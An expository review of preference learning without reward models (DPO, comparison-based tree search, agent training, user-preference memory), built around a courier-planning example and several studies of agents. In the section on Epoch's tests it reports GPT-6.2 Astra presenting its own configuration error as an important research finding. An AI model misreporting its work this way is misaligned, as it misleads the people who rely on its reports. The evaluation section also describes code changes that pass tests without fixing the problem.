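He and colleagues also trained a policy with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Its reward and win rate rose together throughout the run. However, DPO had the higher win rate at small departures from the reference policy, before its win rate began to fall. The result comes from one dataset, and with further training the reward model's scores might have stopped matching the win rate.

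Outdated comparisons are also a problem for methods that fit a reward model. When Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept the same rally going forever. They solved this by collecting new comparisons as the agent changed.

Online versions of DPO similarly ask for judgements of the policy's latest responses, but the judge is often a reward model, which DPO was meant to remove. He et al. propose having the policy write new responses during training and score them with its own implicit reward, giving these scores less weight than the human comparisons. In their tests, the combined method beat DPO and several reward-model methods. This is somewhat surprising given how badly implicit rewards can handle rewording, though the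 human comparisons may limit the errors.

### When the two routes differ in theory

DPO and the two-stage method start from the same objective but can give different results. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that their results match when data is unlimited, training is perfect, and the networks can express both the true reward and the best policy. When the networks can't express both, the result depends on which network is too limited.

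| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best behaviour** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | Two-stage at least as good | Either can win |

A reward model that is too simple loses information about people's choices, and training the policy with that model can't recover it. This is a realistic problem because the reward model is sometimes much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues mention a 2022 system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. DPO avoids the problem by fitting the policy directly to people's choices.

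When a model is too simple to represent the optimal policy, the two-stage method looks for the policy it can represent that has the highest expected reward after the KL penalty. DPO looks for the one that best predicts the comparisons, which can score lower on that measure. Shi and colleagues prove that even a sophisticated online version of DPO may not close this gap.

Planning may often belong in the bottom-left cell of the table, because it is usually easier to say what makes a delivery good than to work out how to make one. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is consistent with this. It shows that an implicit reward can be accurate even when the policy plans poorly, but an agent trained with DPO uses the policy to choose its actions.

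DPO can also need more data than fitting a reward model. Shi and colleagues construct a task with d features, of which only k affect the true reward. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a suitable method of fitting a reward model has an error of roughly k log(d)/n. If 5 features out of 1,000 matter, the second figure is about 29 times smaller, ignoring constants. The reward-model method can use the fact that most features are irrelevant, but DPO expresses the reward through the policy's probabilities, which can hide that simple structure. The example is deliberately constructed, and the advantage disappears if every feature affects the reward a little.

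### When leaving out the reward model wins

The case for leaving out the reward model is strongest when an already capable policy needs only a slight change, such as an adjustment to a chatbot's tone, and the training comparisons use responses much like those the policy will later give. In He and colleagues' experiments, DPO had the better win rate for small changes like these, and it is cheaper and simpler to run. Leaving out the reward model also makes sense if the only affordable one would be much weaker than the policy.

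CPL is attractive for robots and other agents that take many steps when engineers have a large fixed set of clips, many comparisons per clip, and raters who judge the agent's decisions rather than its luck. Results with human labels are too mixed to show how often these conditions hold.

Some of the faults that people blame on reward models may come from how engineers fit those models. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) keeps a reward for each step but drops the Bradley–Terry formula. Its method learns what the preferred clips have in common and rewards the agent for behaving similarly. Performance stayed stable when up to 20% of the labels were wrong, while some rival methods lost up to 73% of their score on some datasets. Labeling errors on this scale are plausible, since human raters disagree with one another about a quarter of the time.

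Direct training is harder to justify for the courier than for the chatbot. Dispatchers probably care about a handful of features, such as arrival time, contents, fuel and risk, which a reward model might learn from relatively few comparisons. Road closures will force the courier onto routes that no dispatcher has compared, and a separate reward model can at least be tested on those routes before the courier drives them.

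Rajaram and colleagues point out that explicit rewards also let designers add known rewards to learned ones. If the price of fuel doubles, the courier's designers can subtract the extra cost from the reward model's score and retrain the policy without asking dispatchers anything. A policy trained directly on old comparisons has the old price built into its probabilities and has no separate score to correct.

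## How does a planner choose between plans if it has no reward model?

If the courier's designers remove the reward model and leave a comparator, a procedure that takes two outcomes and returns the better one, the planner can find the best plan by comparing the plans' outcomes in a knockout tournament. This takes one fewer comparison than there are plans. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are about 9.8 million plans, so the planner needs about 9.8 million comparisons.

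A planner with a reward model can avoid most of this work, because it can score a plan before finishing it. If the first two hours of a route already carry a larger penalty than some complete route, the planner can drop every plan that begins that way. A planner without a reward model can't do this, because its comparator needs outcomes and an unfinished plan doesn't have one yet.

### Searching with comparisons

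Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go, scores unfinished plans by completing them with random actions. It builds a tree of possible action sequences by repeating four steps: it follows promising actions until it reaches a situation with an untried action, adds the situation that action leads to, takes random actions from there to the end, and uses the final score to update the average for every action along the path. It favors actions that have high averages or have been tried only a few times.

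Averages need numbers. Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018), in *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replace them with a table of wins. For each pair of actions i and j in a situation, the algorithm records w_ij, the number of times i has led to a better result than j, with a tie counting as half. It then calculates an optimistic estimate of how often i beats j:

u_ij = w_ij / (w_ij + w_ji) + √(α ln t / (w_ij + w_ji))

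Here t is the number of comparisons so far and α controls how much the algorithm explores. Each round goes as follows.

1. Find the actions whose estimate is at least 0.5 against every other action, and pick one of them.
2. Pick its hardest competitor, the action with the highest estimate against it.
3. Follow both actions. If an action leads to a situation already in the tree, start again from step 1 there. Otherwise add the situation to the tree and play random actions.
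4. Compare the two results, record the win, and pass only the better result back to the previous situation.

Suppose the bridge has beaten the tunnel in 6 of 8 comparisons, with t = 20 and α = 0.5. The tunnel's estimate against the bridge is 0.25 + 0.43 = 0.68, so the tunnel remains a candidate. If the bridge has won 48 of 64, with t = 160, the estimate is 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 and the tunnel is no longer a candidate. Once one action is clearly best, the algorithm can pick it as its own competitor, which saves a run.

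Joppen and colleagues tested this on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 grid until they are in order. They compared their algorithm with an ordinary tree search. Both cut off long random runs and used a standard estimate of the distance to the solution. The ordinary search used the estimate itself, while their algorithm used only which of two positions was closer. With fewer than about 1,000 simulated moves per real move, both lost most games and the ordinary search did somewhat better. With more, their algorithm usually won slightly more often. It was also less sensitive to badly chosen settings, although with such settings it improved more slowly.

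This kind of search can work without the sizes of the numbers, at least in a small puzzle. But no person made the comparisons, and the searches simulated between 100 and 5 million moves for each real one. A dispatcher couldn't make comparisons for that many moves, so a real courier would need either a written ranking or a learned judge, like An and colleagues' network.

### Exponential growth and the ordinal fix

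Following two actions in every situation takes a lot of computation. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) point out in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* that a path through n situations becomes a tree of 2^n − 1 situations with 2^(n−1) random runs. A path of 10 becomes 1,023 situations and 512 runs. The algorithm also does not use transitivity, so comparing each of ten actions with every other takes 45 comparisons, whereas ten tries would give each action a first average.

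Their solution is to remember old results. If every result has a place on a single scale from worst to best, the algorithm can follow one path per round, as ordinary tree search does, and compare the new result with the ones it has stored. Each action gets a Borda score, which is its average chance of beating another available action:

B(a) = average of P(a beats b) over all other actions b

Comparing actions' scores in pairs, instead of averaging them, can change which action looks best. Suppose one action has produced scores of 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and another 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The first has the higher average, 0.4 to 0.3, but the second scores higher in two thirds of the pairs.

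Joppen and Fürnkranz compared six game-playing programs on seven video games, under four limits on the number of simulated moves. The ordinal search had the best average rank, 1.9, compared with 3.1 for ordinary tree search and 4.3 for the earlier comparison-based method. The Borda score took 3 to 20 times as long to calculate as an average, but the results don't reflect this extra time because the limits counted moves, not time.

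They explain the advantage of ordinal search with a game in which the agent has to jump over deadly gaps. A few deaths pull the average score for jumping below the score for standing still, so a search that goes by average score stands still. An ordinal search jumps if jumping turns out better than standing still more often than it turns out worse.

Choosing the plan that wins the most comparisons is sensible in a game, but it goes wrong for the courier. The fast plan arrives in one hour with probability 0.95, and when it does, it beats anything the slow plan can produce. Counting ties as half, it wins about 95% of comparisons. This holds for both the vaccine and the papers, as long as the dispatcher even slightly prefers an earlier delivery. An ordinal planner therefore chooses the fast plan for both, although the slow plan is better for the papers. Maximising the chance of delivery leads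 to the opposite mistake, which is choosing the slow plan for the vaccine.

This happens because the comparator judges single results, which is also the cause when raters always pick the better result. Comparing gambles, meaning sets of possible results with their probabilities, would avoid the problem, but the dispatcher or the learned judge would then have to weigh those probabilities.

### Learning which plans people choose

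A planner needs less search if it has a record of the plans a user tends to choose. *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences* (Li, Cushing and colleagues, 2010) represents this record as a set of recipes with probabilities. In its example, the task "travel" breaks down into going by train with probability 0.8 or by bus with probability 0.2, and each of these breaks down into buying a ticket, getting in and getting out, in the appropriate order. Hitch-hiking would also get the user there, but this user hates it, so no recipe includes it.

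A plan's probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices in it. This gives a half-built plan a score. A plan that starts with a choice of probability 0.2 can't end up above 0.2, so a planner could try the other branch first. (Li and colleagues left connecting their system to a planner for later work.)

The system learns the recipes from observed plans, which it treats as sentences whose words are actions. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring actions, such as getting in and getting out, replaces the pair with a new symbol, and repeats this until every observed plan reduces to the top-level task. It also looks for repeated actions that suggest a loop. To set the probabilities, it finds the most likely way to produce each plan from the recipes, counts how often it used each recipe, and uses those frequencies as the new probabilities. It repeats these steps until the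 probabilities stabilise.

Past choices can misrepresent preferences because people often do what they can, not what they would like. A poor graduate student may prefer to travel by car but nearly always walk. Li and colleagues correct for this by taking into account which alternatives were available each time. Suppose a traveller who could take a plane or a train flew 3 times and took the train once. When the options were a train and a bicycle, the traveller took the train 5 times and cycled once. Simple counting makes the train the favourite, with 6 trips out of 10. But the traveller chose the plane over the train by 3 to 1 and the train over the bicycle by 5 to 1, which implies a preference for the plane over the bicycle of 15 to 1. The corrected weights for the plane, train and bicycle are therefore 15, 5 and 1, which give probabilities of 71%, 24% and 5%.

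A planner can use a learned distribution to choose between plans if the odds between any two plans stay the same whatever else is available, and if what people want doesn't depend on what is possible. The Bradley–Terry model relies on the first assumption too, with the logarithm of a plan's probability as its score. In that sense, the learned distribution works much like a reward model for whole plans.

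Li and colleagues tested the correction on simulated users whose favourite plans were seldom available. They scored the system 1 for choosing the plan the user preferred, −1 for choosing the other, and 0 for declining to choose. The correction raised the average score from 0.342 to 0.847 in a package-delivery task and from 0.605 to 0.706 in a mining task. With randomly generated users and plenty of data, the uncorrected system did slightly worse than guessing. The tests were designed to be close to the worst case, so the correction would probably matter less for a user who can usually get what they want.

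The recipes have no conditions, so they can't express "in Europe, prefer trains to planes". A designer can get around this by treating "drive with a vaccine" and "drive with papers" as separate actions, but each extra distinction makes learning harder. The recipes also favour short plans, because each extra pass through a loop multiplies the probability by a number below 1. As a result, a user who likes long scenic drives will look like one who likes short drives.

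### Preferences that belong to the agent

Some systems described as learning preferences without rewards don't learn from users at all. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, present one called Pepper. The agent first explores to build a model of its environment, which then stays fixed. From that point it acts in short episodes, and after each one it updates a count for every kind of situation:

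new count = old count + learning rate × number of visits

The more often the agent has visited a kind of situation, the more it prefers that kind. It keeps a count for each kind, starting at 1, and its preferences are proportional to these counts. If the learning rate is 1 and the agent visits three kinds of situation 8 times, once and never, the counts become 9, 2 and 1, and the preferences 75%, 17% and 8%. The planner then picks actions that it predicts will lead to preferred situations or reduce its uncertainty about the world.

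Pepper agents settled into a small area of a simulated frozen lake when the map never changed. When the map changed every 20 steps, they ranged much more widely, and when it changed at every step, they went back to heading for one of two spots. In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents learned to prefer looking at grey walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there.

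Pepper solves the planning problem by giving each predicted situation a learned probability, which can guide a half-built plan. But the preferences come from the agent's own history, not from a written goal or user feedback. A courier agent that learned this way might come to prefer the depot car park because it had often been there. Sajid and colleagues warn that removing the reward also removes the designer's only clear way to control what the agent does, and that Pepper would be unsuitable for applications such as autonomous vehicles.

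### Training the planning into the policy

Another approach is to make the comparisons during training. If training on good and bad runs gives the agent a good enough policy, it can pick each action directly, without comparing plans while it works. To train the agent this way with DPO, engineers take two complete runs, label one as better, and apply the usual DPO loss to the sum of the log-ratios over each run's steps.

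The difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result. Suppose two courier trips are identical for six steps. On the seventh, one courier takes a wrong turn, then makes 13 sensible decisions but arrives too late. The six shared steps cancel out of the loss, but training penalizes the 13 sensible decisions as heavily as the wrong turn.

Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, match similar moments in a good run and a bad run and compare the actions taken at each. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions using web search, code and other tools. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the model scored 17.2% before training and 21.3% after DPO on whole runs. Adding the step-by-step comparisons raised the score to 36.2%, and giving more weight to comparisons that were hard for the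 model raised it to 41.7%.

Users had no part in these "preferences". For each question, the system generated four runs and scored them with

score = correct (1 or 0) − 0.05 × tool calls / most in the group − 0.05 × steps / most in the group

The highest-scoring run became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring run the rejected one. GPT-4o decided which answers were correct. Since the penalties can't exceed 0.1 in total, a correct run always scores higher than an incorrect one, and the penalties only affect the ranking of runs that are equally correct. Freire and Delgado designed the same kind of objective for planners, a written goal with small written penalties, although the training method here comes from preference learning.

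*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) compares individual actions rather than whole runs. It starts with expert runs from a stronger model or a script. At each step, the model being trained generates four actions. Of those that differ from the expert's, the method keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Training then makes the expert's action more likely relative to that one. Both actions start from the same situation, so it is clear which decision the comparison concerns.

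The clearest test was a set of customer-service tasks with a simulated shopper. A 9-billion-parameter model completed 21.7% of them after only imitating the expert and 41.4% after Agentic-DPO. Standard reinforcement learning reached 40.0%, but each training step took 13.6 times as long as an imitation step, compared with 1.6 times for Agentic-DPO. A method that applied DPO to whole runs averaged 20.9%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points between training runs. It did better with smaller models (28.5% and 32.6%), so comparing whole runs seems to work, but unreliably.

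Chen and Yuille note that their method only learns about situations in the expert's runs. It also assumes that the expert's action is the right one. If the expert took the bridge and the model proposed an equally good tunnel, training would treat the tunnel as a mistake.

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that direct preference optimization (DPO) on successes and failures tends to concentrate the policy on a single successful route. This is a problem when conditions change. For example, an agent that buys a laptop charger through one brand's page has no fallback if that page is unavailable. The paper's method is to return to points along a successful run, try other actions there, and record which ones also lead to success. The policy is then trained to spread probability over all the successful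 actions and away from the failures. Agents trained this way recovered more often when the researchers replaced one of their actions.

The courier would benefit from keeping both the bridge and the tunnel available, but the labels still record only whether each run succeeded. If the dispatcher prefers the bridge because the tunnel shakes the vaccine, the data will not show that preference.

### Scoring half-built plans with the policy

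A trained policy can also guide a search. When actions have certain results, the earlier formula for a clip's total reward, with V as the best score still achievable, rearranges to

reward so far + V(now) = V(start) + sum of β log(π/π_ref) over the steps so far

Every plan that begins at the depot has the same V(start), so ranking partial plans by their log-ratios ranks them by the reward collected so far plus the most reward still achievable. A comparator of finished outcomes can't provide this information.

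For example, let β be 0.5. Suppose the trained policy gives the opening turns of the bridge route a probability of 0.8 and the reference policy gives them 0.4. The sum for the bridge route is 0.5 × ln(0.8/0.4) ≈ 0.35. If the probabilities for the tunnel route are 0.2 and 0.6, its sum is about −0.55, so the planner should extend the bridge route first.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) develop this idea for language models in *From r to Q\**. They show that if the search also penalizes steps the reference policy would rarely take, the best partial answer is the one to which the trained policy assigns the highest probability. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step, produced better answers than the DPO policy did without it.

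This could help an agent whose policy ranks routes well but rarely produces a good one, as in the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment. However, that experiment tested rankings of complete routes. The equation holds exactly only for a perfectly trained policy. A policy trained on comparisons of whole trips may assign the right total to a trip but the wrong amounts to individual steps. A search would then abandon good routes early. The equation also fails when chance affects the results, as it does at the courier's shortcut.

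### Preferences kept as notes

So far, changing the agent's preferences has required more training. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) train a single policy on many tasks and include some comparisons for each task in the policy's input. The policy can then adapt to a new task from a few comparisons, without further training. In navigation and robot-control tests, it performed about as well as similar systems that received rewards, though a hidden reward function can supply the comparisons in such tests.

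Language-model agents can record a user's preferences in ordinary sentences instead. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a separate memory for each user and works in a loop. If a request is ambiguous, the agent asks about it before acting. It then looks up relevant notes and acts on them. Afterwards, it updates the notes with any correction from the user. A language model decides which feedback to keep and condenses it into short notes.

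The courier might be told "take the quick route for vaccines, but save fuel on everything else", and that note would go into the dispatcher's file. To express this preference, a weighted sum needs a specially designed feature, and Li and colleagues' recipes need separate actions. The dispatcher can also read the note and correct it.

Liang and colleagues tested the agent on object-handling tasks and online shopping. In each, the agent first had to learn a user's preferences from scratch and then adapt when they changed. The full system learned substantially faster than an agent without a memory, and did better than agents that could only ask beforehand or only take corrections afterwards. Asking first prevents mistakes with a new user, whereas an agent with a clear but outdated note has no reason to ask, so only a correction will reveal that the note is wrong.

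Language models played the users in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, and they may answer questions more patiently and consistently than people do. Notes also leave the hardest part of the courier's decision to the language model. Given the note "Take the quick route for vaccines", the model must still decide whether to accept a 5% chance of losing the parcel. A dispatcher could write "accept up to a 1% greater risk for each hour saved", but few people would think of their preferences in that form.

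### Planning with a reward model

A planner that does have a reward model can score each imagined step as it goes. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, describe an agent that learns three things together: a reward model fitted to comparisons of clips, a model of how the world responds to actions, and a value function that estimates the long-run score from any situation. At every step the agent imagines many action sequences, each H steps long, and scores them with

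score = sum of γ^t × (reward + bonus) over H steps + γ^H × (value at the end + bonus)

The planner carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. The value added at the end of each sequence estimates everything beyond the last imagined step, so the planner can judge a plan without following it to completion. The exploration bonuses are larger where several copies of the models disagree. They steer the agent towards situations where it has the most to learn, and so towards clips worth asking the user about.

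On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the full method's success rate averaged 76.1% over the course of training, compared with 62.6% for a version without the bonuses or the matching rule for choosing which clips to compare. Two methods that fit reward models but don't plan scored 61.6% and 60.8%. Planning alone added very little, and most of the gain came from using uncertainty to decide what to try and what to ask. The comparisons came from the tasks' true reward functions, not from people. Nabail and colleagues didn't test a planner without a reward model, so their results don't show whether the courier needs one.

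### What survives a change in the roads

The best argument for keeping a reward model is that the agent can reuse it when the environment changes. A policy combines what the user wants with how the world works, and there is no simple way to update one without the other.

In the earlier example, the courier reaches the junction after one hour, with a vaccine due within four. The shortcut takes one hour but is blocked 30% of the time. The main road normally takes three hours, but this time roadworks add another hour.

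| | Before the roadworks | After the roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for arriving within four hours | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for arriving later | 0 | 0 |
| Expected score, main road | 1 | 0 |
| Expected score, shortcut | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Regret of taking the main road | 0 | 0.7 |
| Regret of taking the shortcut | 0.3 | 0 |

The rewards are the same in both columns, because the dispatcher still wants the vaccine within four hours, but the regrets have reversed. A planner with those rewards and an up-to-date map will switch to the shortcut. A policy trained on the old regrets, for example by contrastive preference learning, will keep taking the main road, and every vaccine will spoil. An advantage function learned under the old conditions has the same problem, because advantage is regret with the sign changed. To fix either, the designers would need comparisons made under the new conditions, or some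 way to separate the preferences in the old comparisons from the road conditions at the time.

Li and colleagues draw a similar distinction between what people usually do and what they prefer. A record of usual behaviour predicts future behaviour only while the same options are available. The underlying preference can predict what someone will do in a new situation, such as when the graduate student gets a travel grant.

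Like a reward model, a goal, a note or a comparator can still apply after the roadworks if it concerns results and not the actions that used to produce them. The goal "the parcel is at the clinic" still makes sense, as does the note about vaccines, and a comparator can still rank four hours above five. A reward model's particular advantage is that it also supplies numbers for planning, which a goal or a comparator doesn't.

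To reuse the reward model, though, the planner needs an accurate model of the new roads, because good rewards combined with an old map lead to the same spoiled vaccines. If the agent normally runs on a trained policy, as the one in UBP2 does once its supply of comparisons runs out, it must retrain that policy, but it can do so with the existing reward model and no new human answers. The reward model must also have learned the right reason for people's choices. If dispatchers preferred trips on the main road because those trips arrived in time, a network might reward using the road itself. The original comparisons would fit either a preference for the road or a preference for punctuality, so the mistake would appear only after the roadworks began.

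## What happens when agents are tested on both task success and user preferences?

Software projects often judge a code change twice. Automated tests check whether the change does what it should, so passing them is a written goal. A project maintainer then decides whether to accept the change, and may reject it for reasons the tests don't cover. Comparing the two results gives a rough measure of how much the written goal leaves out.

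### Passing the tests and passing review

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent solves a problem if its change to the code passes the tests. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 of the problems. For each change, they either accepted it or asked for more work and gave a reason. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written it.

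Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so the researchers measured a baseline by mixing in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%, or half the human rate.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below their test scores. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have made it into the project. Without the adjustment, the average gap was about 35 points.

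The size of the gap depends on the 68% baseline. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes and been more likely to accept them as a result. If so, the true baseline is lower and the gap is smaller than 24 points. As a separate check, the maintainers estimated how far each change had progressed towards being acceptable. Counting anything above 80% as a pass gave similar results, even though about 85% of the human changes met this fairly lenient threshold.

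The gap also seemed to be growing, since adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But the evidence is weak. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Why the maintainers said no

When maintainers rejected a change, they chose from three main reasons: it didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

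Only the third, poor code, is clearly about preferences, because the change may meet the goal completely and the maintainer may still not want it. If a change passes its tests without fixing the problem, the tests are a bad measure of the goal, and better tests would close that part of the gap. The 24-point gap includes both kinds of failure, so it overstates how much difference the maintainers' preferences would make if the goal were measured well.

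The mix of failures varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 had fewer test failures but more failures on code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models, although it passed about as many tests as the best of them.

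The researchers do not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after feedback, and better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the usual automatic checks. But the researchers removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to object to missing tests, which favoured the agents.

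The main results also assume that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. This looks reasonable, because when the maintainers reviewed 31 failing changes for 27 problems, the researchers found only one problem where the tests had excluded a valid solution.

### Newer models and office work

The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models on its own staff's work. In its October round, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the information a new employee would have, its own workspace and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

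The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on Epoch's checklist for judging employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected every piece of the models' work or sent it back for revision. The score also doesn't mean that 65% of the job is done, since the models may have met the easier items.

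Some of the failures were plain mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Other failures were closer to failures of taste. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, whereas Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. But models can meet the standard on narrower work. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

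*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models, including the two in the title. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that an employer would accept a model's work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at extremely hard problems and poor at working out what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but it fits Epoch's results.

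### Training on success alone

These tests reveal a gap but don't show what would close it. The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), in which Sun, Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of one 36-billion-parameter language model on different combinations of three rewards.

In separate tasks, the agents had to find the functions in a program that needed changing to fix a problem and answer difficult research questions using a search tool. The researchers used a language model to make each request vague, then let the agent question a simulated user, another language model that could see the original request. Each simulated user had one of 20 preferences about the conversation, such as wanting no questions or wanting questions only at the start.

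The three rewards were:

- **Productivity:** a score for completing the task, up to 1.
- **Proactivity:** a bonus of 0.05 if the user could easily answer every question, minus 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work, such as reading through code.
- **Personalisation:** a bonus of 0.05 for fully respecting the user's preference, minus a penalty for each violation.

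The total reward is the sum of the scores for task success, user effort and user preference, and its weights mean that effort can outweigh success. Suppose two agents both respect the user's preference. One that gives the right answer after asking two questions that need extra work scores 1 − 1 + 0.05 = 0.05, while one that gives a wrong answer after asking only easy questions scores 0.10. Truong and colleagues used penalties that were too small to have this effect.

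The results below are for the programming task. Success measures how well the agent's list of functions matches the correct one. Low effort is the percentage of sessions that demanded little of the user. The last column is the percentage of sessions in which the agent respected the user's preference, counting only those in which it asked something.

| Training | Success | Low effort | Preference respected |
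|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Success and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| Success and preference | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training on success alone raised success by 18 points, but the agent respected users' preferences less often than before training. Training on all three rewards gave almost the same success and much better scores on the other two measures. The pattern was the same on the research questions. After training on success alone, success was 25.5% and the agent respected the preference in 48.2% of sessions, down from 64.8% before training. With all three rewards, those figures were 26.6% and 76.9%.

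So the agent could have respected the preferences with very little loss of task success. It stopped because the reward did not encourage it to continue. For example, one simulated user wanted data in JSON format. The untrained model complied almost every time, but after training without the personalisation reward, its score on this preference fell to about 0.3.

The effort and personalisation rewards conflicted somewhat. Adding the personalisation reward to the success and effort rewards lowered the low-effort score from 87.2 to 75.6. Leaving out the effort reward seems to have hurt success slightly, which Sun and colleagues attribute to agents asking many poor questions instead of finding out what is blocking them.

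The trained agent learned when and what to ask. It asked at least one question in 100% of sessions with vague programming requests, up from 50% before training, but the proportion stayed low for precise requests. The agent also improved on eight preferences it hadn't seen in training. When it had to write the whole fix, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on vague requests but fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%, on precise ones, where there was little to ask about.

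The experiment tests what happens when an objective includes preferences, but not whether an agent can learn those preferences from users. The researchers wrote all 20 preferences. Simple rules check six of them, and a language model judges the other 14 against written instructions. The researchers didn't fit a reward model to human feedback. In that respect, the objective resembles the hand-written sums used in planning, with a language model measuring some of the terms.

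### What programmers made of it

Sun and colleagues also recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with three anonymous agents: GPT-5, the original 36-billion-parameter model and the version trained on all three rewards. Together they completed 100 sessions with each agent.

| Agent | Problems resolved | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 3.79 |
| Trained on all three rewards | 71% | 3.75 |
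| Original model | 70% | 3.45 |

The trained agent resolved far fewer problems than GPT-5 but received almost the same rating. It resolved about as many problems as the original model but received a higher rating. These results suggest that people care about how an agent works with them, not only whether it succeeds.

These numbers don't show how much task success users would give up for an agent that follows their preferences. The participants could see the full problem and the correct human solution, and they didn't depend on the result, so a failed session had little effect on them. A programmer with a broken product might care much more about the 14-point difference. The study also left out the agent trained on success alone, so the evidence that such training damages interaction still comes only from simulated users.

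Participants said the trained agent asked roughly the right number of questions in 79% of sessions, but some complained about generic or excessive questions. The agent also asked more questions that took real work to answer than the other two agents did, though it had asked almost none of these with simulated users.

### Remembering what a user likes

An agent that works with the same person repeatedly can learn from earlier sessions. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, describe one that does this without a reward model and without retraining the language model. A small network reads each conversation and writes notes such as "when doing code generation, use Python". Notes that always apply go straight into the agent's instructions. For the rest, the system scores each note and uses the ones with the highest scores:

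score = relevance to the request + (user vector · note vector)

Each vector is a list of numbers, and the dot product in brackets is higher when the two vectors point in similar directions. For example, suppose two notes have relevance scores of −0.5 and −0.7. If the user vector adds nothing to the first and 0.3 to the second, the second then scores higher, at −0.4 compared with −0.5.

The user vector is the sum of a long-term part, which the system keeps between sessions, and a short-term part, which it resets. Both start at zero and change with the user's replies. A simple rule gives each reply a score between −1 and 1. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" lower the score, and words such as "thanks" raise it. The vector moves towards the notes the agent has just used if the score is higher than usual for that user, and away from them if it is lower.

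A user may write "redo" because of an algebra error unrelated to the notes, so the system makes only a small update when a bad reply follows a relevant note and a much larger one when it found no relevant note. Without such a correction, the vectors grew too large and drifted in the wrong direction.

Hao and colleagues tested the system on maths and coding problems with 60 simulated users, who had an average of 43 preferences each. Every user had 60 sessions of up to ten turns. A timeout is a session that ran out of turns before the task was completed. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

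| Method | Success | Timeouts | User's tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes chosen with a user vector | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |
| Written summary after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| Notes chosen by relevance alone | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |
| All notes | 50.9% | 33.4% | 226.8 |

Compared with no memory, the user vector reduced the amount the user had to write by 17% but barely changed the success rate. Its advantage over written summaries was smaller. The success rate was 0.9 points higher, which could easily be chance, the timeout rate was 2.4 points lower, and users wrote 7% fewer tokens. The last two differences were statistically significant in a one-sided test, but the drop in timeouts would not be significant in a two-sided test.

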